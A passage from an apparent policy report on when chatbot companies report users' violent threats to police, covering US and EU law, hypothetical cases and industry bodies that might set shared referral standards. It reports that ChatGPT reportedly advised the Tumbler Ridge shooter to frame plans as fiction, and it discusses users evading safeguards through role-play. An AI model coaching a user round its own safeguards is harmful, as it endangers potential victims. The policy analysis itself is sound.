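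If the Act does not apply, the company would not need an emergency to justify a report. It would be bound mainly by its own terms, state law and any promises it had made to users.

### Why a duty to search could backfire

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It largely doesn't apply when a private company searches its own servers for its own reasons. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that federal agents didn't need a warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen.

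A company can lose this private status if it acts for the state. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests of railway workers and allowed others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made clear that it wanted the results. The Court then upheld both kinds of test as reasonable.

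Most of the case law on online scanning concerns child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires providers to report such material but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that Yahoo and Facebook had not become government agents by investigating a user and reporting him. The companies had their own business reasons to keep abuse off their services, and the law let them decide whether to search.

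A law on violent threats could follow the same pattern and require companies to report threats they find without requiring them to search. If a law instead ordered companies to scan every conversation, they would probably be searching on the government's behalf, without a warrant and without any reason to suspect most of the people whose messages they scanned. A court might then exclude the conversation from a trial, which could make it harder to convict a dangerous person.

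A law could also pressure companies to scan conversations without requiring it. If a company faced heavy fines for every threat it missed, it would have little real choice about scanning. Under *Skinner*, a court could treat strong encouragement as state involvement, but courts have not drawn a clear line for chatbots. Related questions arise under Canada's Charter.

Courts also consider whether anyone at the company viewed the material before the police did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images to known abuse material and reported them, but no employee opened the files. A federal appeals court held that a police officer needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have allowed such viewing because a match with a known image is almost certain to be correct. That reasoning would be weak for a threat, because software that flags a conversation only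 estimates what the user means.

Human review may therefore matter in court as well as reduce mistakes. If a reviewer has read Owen's three evenings of messages, the police can argue that reading them only repeats a private search. If the company also sends six months of chats that nobody there has read, Owen's lawyer could object to officers reading those. The lawyer would first have to show that Owen could reasonably expect privacy in those chats, and a company's published warnings about monitoring would weaken that argument.

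A central body that receives the reports could face the same limits. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court treated the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives companies' reports of child abuse material, as either part of the government or its agent. The court held that the center's analyst conducted a search by opening an email and attachments that the provider had not viewed.

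These rules do not stop the police from acting on a warning. Officers can knock on Owen's door, ask him questions and warn his manager. They can arrest him only if they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe he has committed a crime. They generally need a warrant, his consent or an emergency to enter his home. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), officers who feared a man was suicidal took guns from his home after he left for hospital. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the police's general role in looking after the community did not justify the entry.

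### Is it a threat if only a machine receives it?

Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws on threats assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it. It is unclear whether words typed only to an AI meet that condition.

Florida's law is comparatively broad. It covers written threats to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting, if the writer sends them in a way that lets another person view them. Prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's staff could view the woman's messages and did. Her lawyer can reply that she was writing to a machine and never meant anyone to read the messages.

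Her state of mind matters too. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Someone who honestly believed that nobody would ever read her words would have a good defence. When companies publicise their monitoring, users learn what may happen to their messages, but it also becomes harder for them to use that defence.

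California's law is narrower. The speaker must intend the words to be taken as a threat, and the words must cause the victim sustained and reasonable fear. The Anthropic employee's remark that he was not worried for his own safety would not help a prosecutor, but Amodei's reaction would matter more. The same message to a chatbot could therefore be a felony in Florida but not a crime in California.

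Older cases about private confessions are the nearest precedents. In *People v. Felix* (2001), a man in a California jail told a psychologist that he wanted to kill his former girlfriend. An appeals court overturned his conviction for that threat because prosecutors had not shown that he meant the psychologist to pass it on. In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), a student exchanged emails with another man about violent sexual fantasies. A federal appeals court held that the emails were not threats, because the men had not sent them to intimidate anyone.

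Owen's case resembles *Felix*, since he told a chatbot about his manager and had no reason to think the manager would hear of it. The San Francisco user, by contrast, threatened the head of the company that ran the chatbot, so a prosecutor could argue that he was addressing the company. The Oklahoma man had an even more direct audience, since he was writing to customer support.

None of the three cases has settled the question. The Florida man pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether his messages to ChatGPT were threats, and he had also sent threatening messages to the woman herself.

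A conversation can also be evidence of a different crime. If the police found that Owen had bought a gun and waited outside the warehouse, prosecutors could charge him for those actions and use his messages to show what he intended.

### A judge between the warning and the punishment

Cheon and colleagues recommend a separate control before a referred chat is used to punish its author. They model it on a federal law that protects records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Prosecutors cannot use those records against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. Under the regulations, a judge deciding whether to issue that order considers how serious the crime is, whether the evidence is available elsewhere, and whether the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient and to treatment.

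Under such a rule for chatbots, the police could still use Owen's messages to find him and protect his manager. If they found no gun and no preparations, prosecutors would need a judge's approval to charge him over the words alone. The judge could consider whether Owen expected anyone to read the messages and whether prosecuting him would make anyone safer.

The proposal would give Owen more protection than he would have if the police had obtained his messages with a warrant. Prosecutors might object to that difference, but a judge has to approve a warrant before the police get the messages. When a company decides on its own to send them, a judge may not see them until after an arrest. The proposal would restore an independent check without delaying the warning.

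A stronger objection to the comparison with treatment is that many people who threaten others on a chatbot are not looking for help. Congress protects addiction treatment records because people with addictions might otherwise avoid getting help. A narrower rule could protect only conversations in which the user seemed to be seeking support, but judges and companies would then have to decide which ones qualified. Legislatures would have to write any such rule, because a company cannot control how prosecutors use conversations it has sent to the police.

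### Notice and remedies

A user may never know about a report that the police file away, though one who is arrested will probably learn where the case came from. Under US health privacy rules, patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records, including those made to prevent a serious threat. Chatbot users have no equivalent federal right. Cheon and colleagues recommend notifying users later, which would give a wrongly reported person the chance to challenge the report.

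Even users who were notified would struggle to get a remedy. The Stored Communications Act allows users to sue over a knowing or intentional violation, but a company that relied in good faith on one of the Act's exceptions has a complete defence. If a company broke the Act, a court could exclude the evidence only if there was also a constitutional violation. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, users could not sue under it.

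Users can also sue the police over an unlawful search or arrest, as the man in *Caniglia* did. But officers are often immune from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Users who win might still not get back a job they lost. The Florida man lost his job at an investment bank, though 凤凰网 and 박 disagree about when.

US law provides a little public oversight. Each year, the attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts had their contents given to the Justice Department through emergency disclosures. The attorney general must also summarise the basis for those disclosures where the department closed the investigation without charges, which could reveal something about false alarms. But the requirement applies only to disclosures made to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, so it misses reports sent straight to local police, such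 as Anthropic's reports in San Francisco.

### European data-protection limits

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, including a report to the police. Protecting someone's life can be one basis. The regulation's introductory text also recognises a company's legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases. Sending the police large numbers of conversations in case some proved useful would be harder to justify.

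The company must also send only what is necessary. Chats about mental illness get extra protection because they contain health data. Sending a European user's messages to the FBI would require a further legal basis, since the data would leave the EU.

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to an automated credit score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approved every flag without really reading the conversation might not satisfy the law.

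Europeans also have a better chance of finding out about a report. They can ask a company to tell them who has received their data, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the company must normally name the actual recipients. National laws can restrict that right to protect a criminal investigation. If a company wrongly reports a user, the user can complain to a data-protection authority and claim compensation if the company broke the rules.

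## Should companies share one standard or keep their own?

The same threat may lead to a police visit or to no follow-up at all, depending on which chatbot the user typed it into. A shared standard would replace the companies' separate rules with public rules that they all follow. Its benefit would depend partly on its wording, because rules that sound alike can lead to different decisions about the same person.

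### One user under four rules

Suppose a man called Martin tells a chatbot that everyone has treated him with contempt since his business failed. He adds that he bought a rifle on Saturday and that he has had enough. He names no victim and gives no date.

OpenAI would probably not have reported Martin in 2025, because O'Leary described its test as "credible and imminent planning" and Martin has not mentioned a plan. But the threshold may have been looser than that phrase suggests. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, quotes it as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which is very close to the current wording. Under that version, a reviewer would have had to judge how dangerous Martin was, whether or not he had a plan.

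Under the 2026 threshold, OpenAI could report him. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a user who mentions no target or date can now meet the threshold. Reviewers might disagree about whether he is a man with a grudge who armed himself days ago or a hunter having a bad year. OpenAI's detailed criteria are not public, so nobody outside the company can predict whether it would report him.

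Cheon and colleagues would normally limit referrals to imminent threats against an identifiable target. Martin's messages meet neither condition, so staff could report him only under the study's narrow exception. He has the means, but a reviewer would also have to confirm that he intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Many people buy rifles for lawful reasons, and his remark is too vague to confirm either. The company would instead warn him, restrict his account or point him to counselling. If he then wrote that he had bought the rifle to make people pay and had been watching a building, the company could report him even if he gave no date.

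The last rule, which comes from California's law on psychotherapists, requires an identifiable victim. It would not oblige the company to report Martin, because nothing he wrote points to a particular person. But a victim can be identifiable without being named. If Martin had complained the day before about the business partner who ruined him, a reviewer might be able to work out who was in danger.

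| Rule | Result for Martin | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Probably no referral | Signs of a plan he is about to carry out |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Possible referral | The reviewer's view of how credible and close the danger is |
| Cheon and colleagues' exception | No referral yet | Evidence that he intends an attack and could carry it out |
| Identifiable victim | No duty to report | A clue to whom he might hurt |

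The identifiable-victim rule is not always the most restrictive of the four. California's duty to protect depends on a serious threat of physical violence, which need not be imminent. If Martin wrote that he would shoot his former partner one day, this rule could require a warning, while OpenAI might decide the danger was too distant.

### Arguments for a shared standard

People who might be attacked do not choose which chatbot their attacker uses. Steel and colleagues argue in their policy memo that a user's protection depends on the product, and that each company has chosen how well its product resists. Their audit supports this for chatbot replies, but they did not test referrals. Cheon and colleagues argue that differences in referral policy are also the companies' own choices, because US law allows all six companies they studied to report emergencies but does not require it.

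A common rule could also stop careless companies from gaining an advantage. Reviewers cost money, and a cautious company may lose users to a rival that refuses less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argues in its petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk* that the necessary safeguards already exist but too many companies choose speed and profit over safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties rather than voluntary commitments. However, the petition offers no evidence that weak safeguards are profitable, and lawsuits and bad publicity give companies reasons to be careful.

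A standard that covered only reporting could favour the companies that monitored conversations least. Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, warns that companies might monitor less if knowing about a threat created a legal duty to act on it. The standard would have to cover monitoring too, but in the US a law that ordered companies to search every conversation could turn them into agents of the state.

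Users would also find it easier to learn one rule than six. Cheon and colleagues want people to be able to foresee when a company might send their words to the police, and to contest the decision. Companies could achieve much of this by publishing their separate rules clearly, so this is a stronger argument for openness than for uniformity. A shared standard need not require companies to report users to the police. Geist favours both openness and common standards, but he opposes mandatory reporting because it puts privacy at risk.

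The Saskatchewan news site paNOW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, thinks a "clear and transparent threshold" would benefit companies too, because following the law would protect them from privacy complaints. The Government of British Columbia (2026) later welcomed parts of a federal online safety bill but complained that it lacked a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats.

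A shared standard would give the police reports they could compare. At present, officers may receive a name without the messages, as in San Francisco, or two months of messages without the chatbot's replies, as in Florida. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies send the relevant excerpts and the information needed to identify the user, and that the police use legal process to get anything more. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, argues that experts should screen threats first, so that companies involve the police only when necessary.

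Requiring all companies to report threats would not be enough to make the reports useful. US companies already have a duty to report child sexual abuse material, yet a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues, cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that the reports had quality problems and were too numerous for the police to handle. OpenAI alone made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Reports of threats are much rarer so far, but each one takes more interpretation because a violent sentence, unlike an abuse image, is usually not illegal in itself.

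Outsiders could also check the results if companies had to measure them the same way. In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general jointly demanded stronger safeguards from chatbot companies (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They wanted independent audits, public incident logs and published response timelines, according to MacDailyNews (2025). Their main concern was chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions, but similar audits could cover police referrals.

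Companies can publish more precise numbers, as OpenAI already does for government requests. It reported 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 146 requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other data. It has been less precise about the threats it referred on its own initiative, saying only that there were more than 200 in the third quarter.

### Arguments for separate rules

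Chatbots serve different people for different purposes. Users will confess more often to a companionship app than to one that helps programmers, and an app for teenagers may need stricter limits on information about weapons. In the letter, O'Leary promised to adapt OpenAI's referral criteria to "the Canadian context" and to direct users to helplines in their own region. Constantin reported that even within ChatGPT, OpenAI plans stricter limits on weapons information for under-18s, while its new limits on details of past mass attacks apply at any age.

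This argument is stronger for what the chatbot says than for when the company calls the police. A teenager and an adult may need different replies to the same question, but a credible threat to shoot someone on Friday is equally dangerous from either. Companies do not seem to think thresholds must vary by place. In the documents Cheon and colleagues examined, none of the six companies stated that its referral criteria depended on where the user lived.

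Another reason to keep separate rules is that nobody yet knows where the threshold should be. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, supports bringing AI platforms under online-safety legislation, but told The Logic that the government would have to define any threshold "very narrowly". Companies that try different approaches might find out which works best. OpenAI, for example, is introducing automatic endings for chats in which a user fixates on violence, and may temporarily pause an account after several such endings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Another company could keep the chat open and try to calm the user. If a shared rule required one of these responses now, companies couldn't compare their results.

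But companies can learn from each other's experiments only if they publish the results, and so far they have published almost none. So anyone who defends separate thresholds as a way to learn has a reason to want shared rules on what companies measure and disclose.

A mistake in a shared rule would also affect every company that used it. In the invented example of a company with 100 million users, no longer requiring a threat to be imminent and to name a target led to 2,000 more referrals of harmless people. If five companies of that size adopted the same rule, the total would be about 10,000. If the threshold were too strict, every service would miss the same kind of attacker. Diab expects a legal duty to push companies towards reporting too much, which would make a rule that is too loose more likely.

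For refusals, variety offers little protection against such mistakes, because an attacker can keep trying chatbots until one helps. Variety might help somewhat more for referrals, because a second company might report a user whom the first had not reported, but only if the user wrote to both.

Some developers could not follow a full standard. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer never sees the conversation. The developer therefore cannot review messages, ban an account or call the police. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users may be able to remove that training. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes open-weight models and also runs its own chatbot, so it could monitor the chatbot but not the copies of its models that other people run.

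Steel and colleagues suggest regulating the product people use. They note that Canada can set rules for consumer apps and for the systems developers use to access a model, but has little control over a model trained abroad. Under that approach, a company that offered a chatbot built on DeepSeek's model would be responsible for its own service, but the rules would still not reach a person running the model at home. This limits what a standard can achieve, but is no reason to exempt a service with millions of users whose messages already pass through its computers.

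OpenAI employs trained reviewers, but a start-up with ten employees may have nobody on duty when a threat arrives on Saturday night. Many small companies also build on a larger company's model and inherit its weaknesses. A shared standard could make the model's supplier responsible for basic refusals and give small companies simpler duties, such as passing urgent cases to an outside reviewer.

### Would publishing the rule help people evade it?

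If Martin knew that companies look for a target and a date, he could leave them out. A company might therefore want to keep its threshold secret. Cheon and colleagues propose publishing which facts decide a case but keeping the detection methods private. Tax authorities do something similar when they publish the tax rules but not how they choose whom to audit.

OpenAI has already described its detection methods in general terms, but Martin can't learn from that description which phrases would trigger a flag or how sensitive the software is. Those details would help him, and a company could show them to an independent auditor in confidence.

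A rule is harder to evade if it does not depend on any single fact. Under Cheon and colleagues' exception, leaving out the date would not protect a user who described a weapon and a plan to use it. He would also have to hide his preparations and intent, which would make it harder to get useful help from the chatbot. He could still present the plan as fiction, as ChatGPT reportedly advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to do. OpenAI had not published its detailed criteria at the time, so secrecy did not prevent this kind of evasion.

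Some people also make explicit threats even when they could have known that a company might report them. In 2025, Gizmodo described OpenAI's practice of referring imminent threats to the police. The Florida man still told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He may not have known about the practice, or he may have been too angry to care. Cases like his cannot show how many people read the rules and kept quiet, because those people never came to the company's attention.

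Publishing the rule may therefore lead a careful attacker to reveal less, and the company may lose its only warning. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already told users that they may report threats, so the added risk comes only from explaining which facts matter. Most people could guess that these include a weapon, a victim and a date. This risk is a weak reason to withhold the rule, though it is a good reason to withhold the software's settings.

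### What 21 prosecutors asked companies to do

On 3 December 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to ten companies asking them to adopt the same five safeguards, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. The 21 signatories included the district attorneys of all five New York City boroughs and the top prosecutors in Denver and Seattle. The letters have no legal force, but they show what a shared standard might contain.

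First, the prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could aid gun violence, such as how to modify a firearm illegally, avoid a background check or build an untraceable gun. Compliance would be fairly easy to test, and the rule would apply whatever the user's purpose.

They also want a chatbot to switch to a "crisis protocol" when someone shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. The user could not turn it off by changing the subject or calling the conversation a role play. This would stop people from getting around safeguards by presenting a conversation as fiction, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly did. But a novelist whose character had just bought a gun could also trigger the protocol and be unable to turn it off, so the standard would need a way to correct mistakes, perhaps through a human reviewer.

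The third safeguard is for people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. In their public demands, the prosecutors do not define a serious threat or specify whether it must be imminent or have an identifiable victim. A reviewer might see Martin's conversation because of his rifle, but would still have to choose among the four rules.

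Finally, companies would publish their firearms policies in one place and audit the safeguards for as long as the model was in use, as *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) describes. Repeated audits would matter because an update can make a chatbot safer on one subject and more dangerous on another. Their value would depend on who carried them out and whether the public saw the results.

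The prosecutors criticised OpenAI for its vague ban on help with weapons and for having no policy requiring it to alert the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI said in its April notice that it reports imminent and credible risks, but the company wrote that rule and can change it, and no outside body enforces it.

Their proposal covers only guns, so it would leave out someone who planned to use a knife or a car. It also treats violence and suicide together at several points. Two of the three examples in the letters appear to be suicides, including the death of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had discussed killing himself with a Character.AI chatbot. A wider standard would have to specify when to send a crisis team and when to send the police.

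### A common minimum or one rule for everything?

Companies could share a minimum standard without behaving identically. For chatbot replies, this is fairly simple. Every company would have to refuse to give instructions for building an untraceable gun, for example, but each could choose its own tone and add stricter limits for children.

A company that went beyond a minimum standard for referrals would report more people, so a minimum alone would not protect users of an overcautious chatbot. The standard would also need an upper limit. Eby has asked for a minimum duty for companies to report certain threats. Cheon and colleagues' criteria work mainly as an upper limit, because they set out when a referral is justified without obliging a company to make one. The two proposals are compatible if the duty covers only cases that meet the criteria.

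Lior suggests a narrow duty that would apply only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. It could start with the most serious and credible threats. *Closing the Reporting Gap* concedes that a reporting law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent. A narrow duty would do less damage if it turned out to be a mistake, but it would leave the hardest decisions to the companies.

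Other parts of the standard would have to be identical to be useful. If one company counted every message to police as a referral and another counted only emergencies, their totals could hardly be compared. Companies would also need to define false positives the same way and record the same information about cases that reviewers decided not to report.

Under such an arrangement, a company would have to report Owen, who named his manager, a day and a gun, once a reviewer found his threat credible. It would not be allowed to report Martin for what he has written so far. If Martin added that he had bought the rifle to make people pay and had been watching a building, the company could report him but would not have to. Two companies might still decide his case differently, but both would have published in advance the facts that could lead to a report.

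## Could the companies set a shared standard themselves?

Technology companies already work together against terrorists and child abusers through organisations that they set up and largely fund. Chatbot companies could agree on a shared minimum standard for responding to dangerous intent in the same way. Several of the largest already belong to these organisations, but the existing programmes do not cover when to call the police about a user.

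### Matching known terrorist material

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It had 39 members by the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). When a member finds a terrorist video, its software turns the file into a hash, a number that works as a digital fingerprint. The company adds the hash to a shared database without any information about the user who posted the video. Other members check new uploads against the database. Each company reviews matches under its own rules, so a match does not automatically lead to removal.

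The database holds about 2.4 million hashes, which represent roughly 329,000 distinct images and 79,000 distinct videos but only 200 distinct texts. Chatbot companies deal mostly with text, and a hash is little use for text that nobody has written before. Hashes work well for a film of a massacre because it circulates in many copies, but Owen typed his threat once. If a novelist later typed the same sentence, a match would show only that the words were the same. Hash matching could still detect a user who uploads a known attacker's manifesto, though a reviewer would have to work out whether that user was an admirer or a student writing an essay.

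GIFCT's members also have little practice in sharing information about threats. Of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour, about 2% concern imminent and credible terrorist threats, while three quarters concern the glorification of terrorism. Members have given feedback on only about 2% of all hashes, and nearly all of that feedback agreed with the original label. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate the other labels are.

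### Responding after an attack

GIFCT also alerts its members when an attack may affect their services. If the attacker filmed the violence, GIFCT can declare a Perpetrator Content Incident, and members share hashes of the footage. It can declare a Digital Footprint Incident if the attacker published no footage but was very active online. When the facts are unclear, it uses a looser advisory. GIFCT activated these protocols or their predecessors 14 times in 2025, but only twice for attackers' own footage. Its *News & Updates* page lists five such activations between 18 September and 21 October 2026, in the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia.

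Chatbot companies could adopt the Digital Footprint protocol with few changes. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after her name became public. A shared alert would prompt every chatbot company to search for an attacker's accounts, preserve the conversations and contact the police. That could help investigators find accomplices, but it would come too late to prevent the attack.

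### Sharing signals about people

Companies in Lantern, a programme against online child sexual abuse, share information about people as well as files. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched the programme in 2023. A member that finds an abuser can send the others a signal, such as a web address, a codeword or an account someone has used to try to groom children. Signals can include a person's name, date of birth and contact details, according to a human rights assessment by the consultancy BSR. Companies that receive a signal must investigate for themselves before they act.

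Lantern's members shared nearly a million signals in 2025, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. Twenty-three of the 31 participating companies met the programme's standard for engagement. Competitors will therefore share information about users on a large scale, but these figures don't include how many of the 31,504 accounts belonged to innocent people.

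The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025) explains that companies must pass a compliance review and sign a legal agreement to join the programme, which excludes police, governments, charities and researchers. Excluding the police has an advantage for users, since a signal to another company is not a report to the state. But the exclusions also mean that nobody independent can check whether the signals are right.

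Lantern is a better model for chatbots than GIFCT's database because grooming, like dangerous intent, often emerges over many messages and takes judgment to recognise. But companies agree more easily about child abuse because abuse images are illegal in themselves, unlike most violent messages. US companies report such images to a national clearinghouse, which sorts the reports and passes them to the police.

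### Bringing in governments and civil society

New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in 2019, after the mosque attacks. It is a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, according to the *Christchurch Call* page by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). Its supporters include 56 governments, 19 online service providers and more than 50 civil society organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023).

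Members of the Christchurch Call promise regular public reporting, but GZERO Media's *Call to crack down on terrorist content* (2023) pointed out that they face no real consequences if they break their commitments. France and New Zealand, which launched the Call, have since handed the work to a private foundation. Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed by Its Multistakeholder Community* argued that the wider membership should control the foundation.

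The Call's main advantage is that it includes people from outside the industry. Its foundation brought in outside experts for the Elevate benchmark, which it developed partly in response to Tumbler Ridge. The foundation is also working with ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, to give smaller companies software for handling extremist content. Similar software for threats could help a start-up that cannot afford its own detection team.

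The foundation has also taken part in talks that could lead to a common practice for handling violent users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hire ThroughLine, a start-up that directs users to crisis support when the companies flag a risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported in April that ThroughLine was discussing with the Christchurch Call how to extend this service to violent extremism. A shared contractor could give the three rivals the same process for handling flagged users without a formal standard. But it would not decide when the companies call the police, and a service designed for extremism might miss a man who is angry with his manager but has no extremist views.

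### What the AI companies share with each other

The largest AI developers have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to the models' security, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes this scope as deliberately narrow. A member could use the agreement to warn the others that users get round a safeguard by calling their plans fiction, because that is a weakness in the model, but not to warn them about an individual user such as Owen.

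The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have worked on violent users. In early September 2026, its *Publications* page listed papers on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear security and AI agents, but no title about users who threaten other people.

| Organisation | Chatbot companies that belong include | Would it cover Owen's threat? |
|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Anthropic, Google (through YouTube), Meta, Microsoft | No, it covers terrorism and violent extremism |
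| Lantern | Meta, OpenAI | No, it covers child sexual abuse |
| Christchurch Call | Anthropic, OpenAI | No, it covers terrorist and violent extremist content |
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No, it covers risks specific to advanced AI models |

Formal standards bodies have dealt with AI risk in more general terms. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for managing AI systems, and auditors can certify companies against it. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance that lists dangerous, violent or hateful content among the risks of generative AI. Neither document sets a referral threshold.

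These bodies would be better at setting procedures than at deciding who is dangerous. An auditor could check that a trained person reviewed every referral and recorded the reasons, but could not easily judge whether the reviewer was right about Owen. These bodies can also reach companies that stay out of industry groups. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but NIST lists it, under the name SpaceXAI, as a member of its AI consortium.

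### A banned user who moves to another company

Suppose one company bans Owen, and he opens an account with a competitor the same evening. The second company knows nothing about his earlier messages. If he is more careful this time, its software may never flag him.

The first company could send a warning, as Lantern's members do. It might contain his email address or phone number, the date of the ban and a category such as "threat to a named person". The second company would check whether he had an account and, if so, have someone review it. With a shared blacklist, the second company would instead close his account without looking at what he had written there.

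A warning is easier to justify than a shared blacklist. In the invented example of a company with 100 million users, only about one in 13 of the people it referred was an attacker. That is a good reason for another company to look more closely at someone, but a poor reason to ban them. If five other companies blacklisted everyone it referred, 1,000 harmless people could lose access to six chatbots.

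BSR noted that if several companies in Lantern close a person's accounts because of one unsubstantiated signal, that person has to appeal to each company separately. A standard for threats could require a company that sent a mistaken warning to correct it, and the others to reconsider any action they took because of it. It could also make warnings expire, so that an angry message would not count against someone for years.

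US privacy law also favours a limited warning. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception would not let a company send messages to a competitor. The Act is less strict about giving account details to private companies. A warning that identified Owen without quoting him would therefore be easier to defend, though it would give the second company less information. In Europe, both companies would need a legal basis under the GDPR.

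Even a good warning system would miss people who changed their email address and phone number. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is also weak evidence for sharing information between companies, because the shooter went back to ChatGPT, and OpenAI already had the information it needed to look for her.

### Would a shared standard break antitrust law?

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement through their leaders' public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

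A standard for dangerous intent would be quite different from the conduct alleged in that case. An agreement to slow development could delay better products for every customer, but a rule about when to report Owen would not limit what companies charge, how many users they serve or how quickly they improve their models.

However, an agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Chatbot companies would face less legal risk if they agreed only on necessary safety measures and did not discuss prices, release dates or product plans.

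In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers, including their unpaid debts, partly because each company decided for itself how to treat those customers. A shared blacklist, in which companies agree to refuse service to certain people, would be harder to defend than shared warnings. GIFCT and Lantern both let each member decide how to act on shared information.

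Companies disagree about whether they need special permission to cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for threats, since the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange sensitive information under rules designed to comply with antitrust law, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

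### Would the companies enforce their own rules?

Companies know how their detection software works and what users type, so they could write a more practical standard than most outsiders. They can also act quickly when they want to. Within days of meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised Canada a new threshold. Joint action tends to be slower. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its launch to agree on sharing information. But shared systems can be inexpensive. GIFCT spent about $216,000 on its database and incident response in 2025, not counting what its members spend on their own reviewers.

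Membership rules can also improve what companies do. GIFCT requires its members to publish transparency reports, hear appeals and commit publicly to human rights. In 2025, three companies each published their first transparency report while working with its membership programme. An industry group for chatbot companies could require its members to publish their referral thresholds and use the same method to count referrals.

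The weakness of a body like GIFCT is that companies can leave. X, one of its founders, left in 2025 to focus on its own safety work. Companies also abandon promises they have made individually. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Keeping those pledges could have meant losing a lead over competitors. A reporting rule would be much less of a burden, so companies might be more willing to keep it, but some would still be tempted to cut reviewers when money was short.

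Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted federal oversight but now intend to create the authority themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It is unclear whether the authority will deal with violent users.

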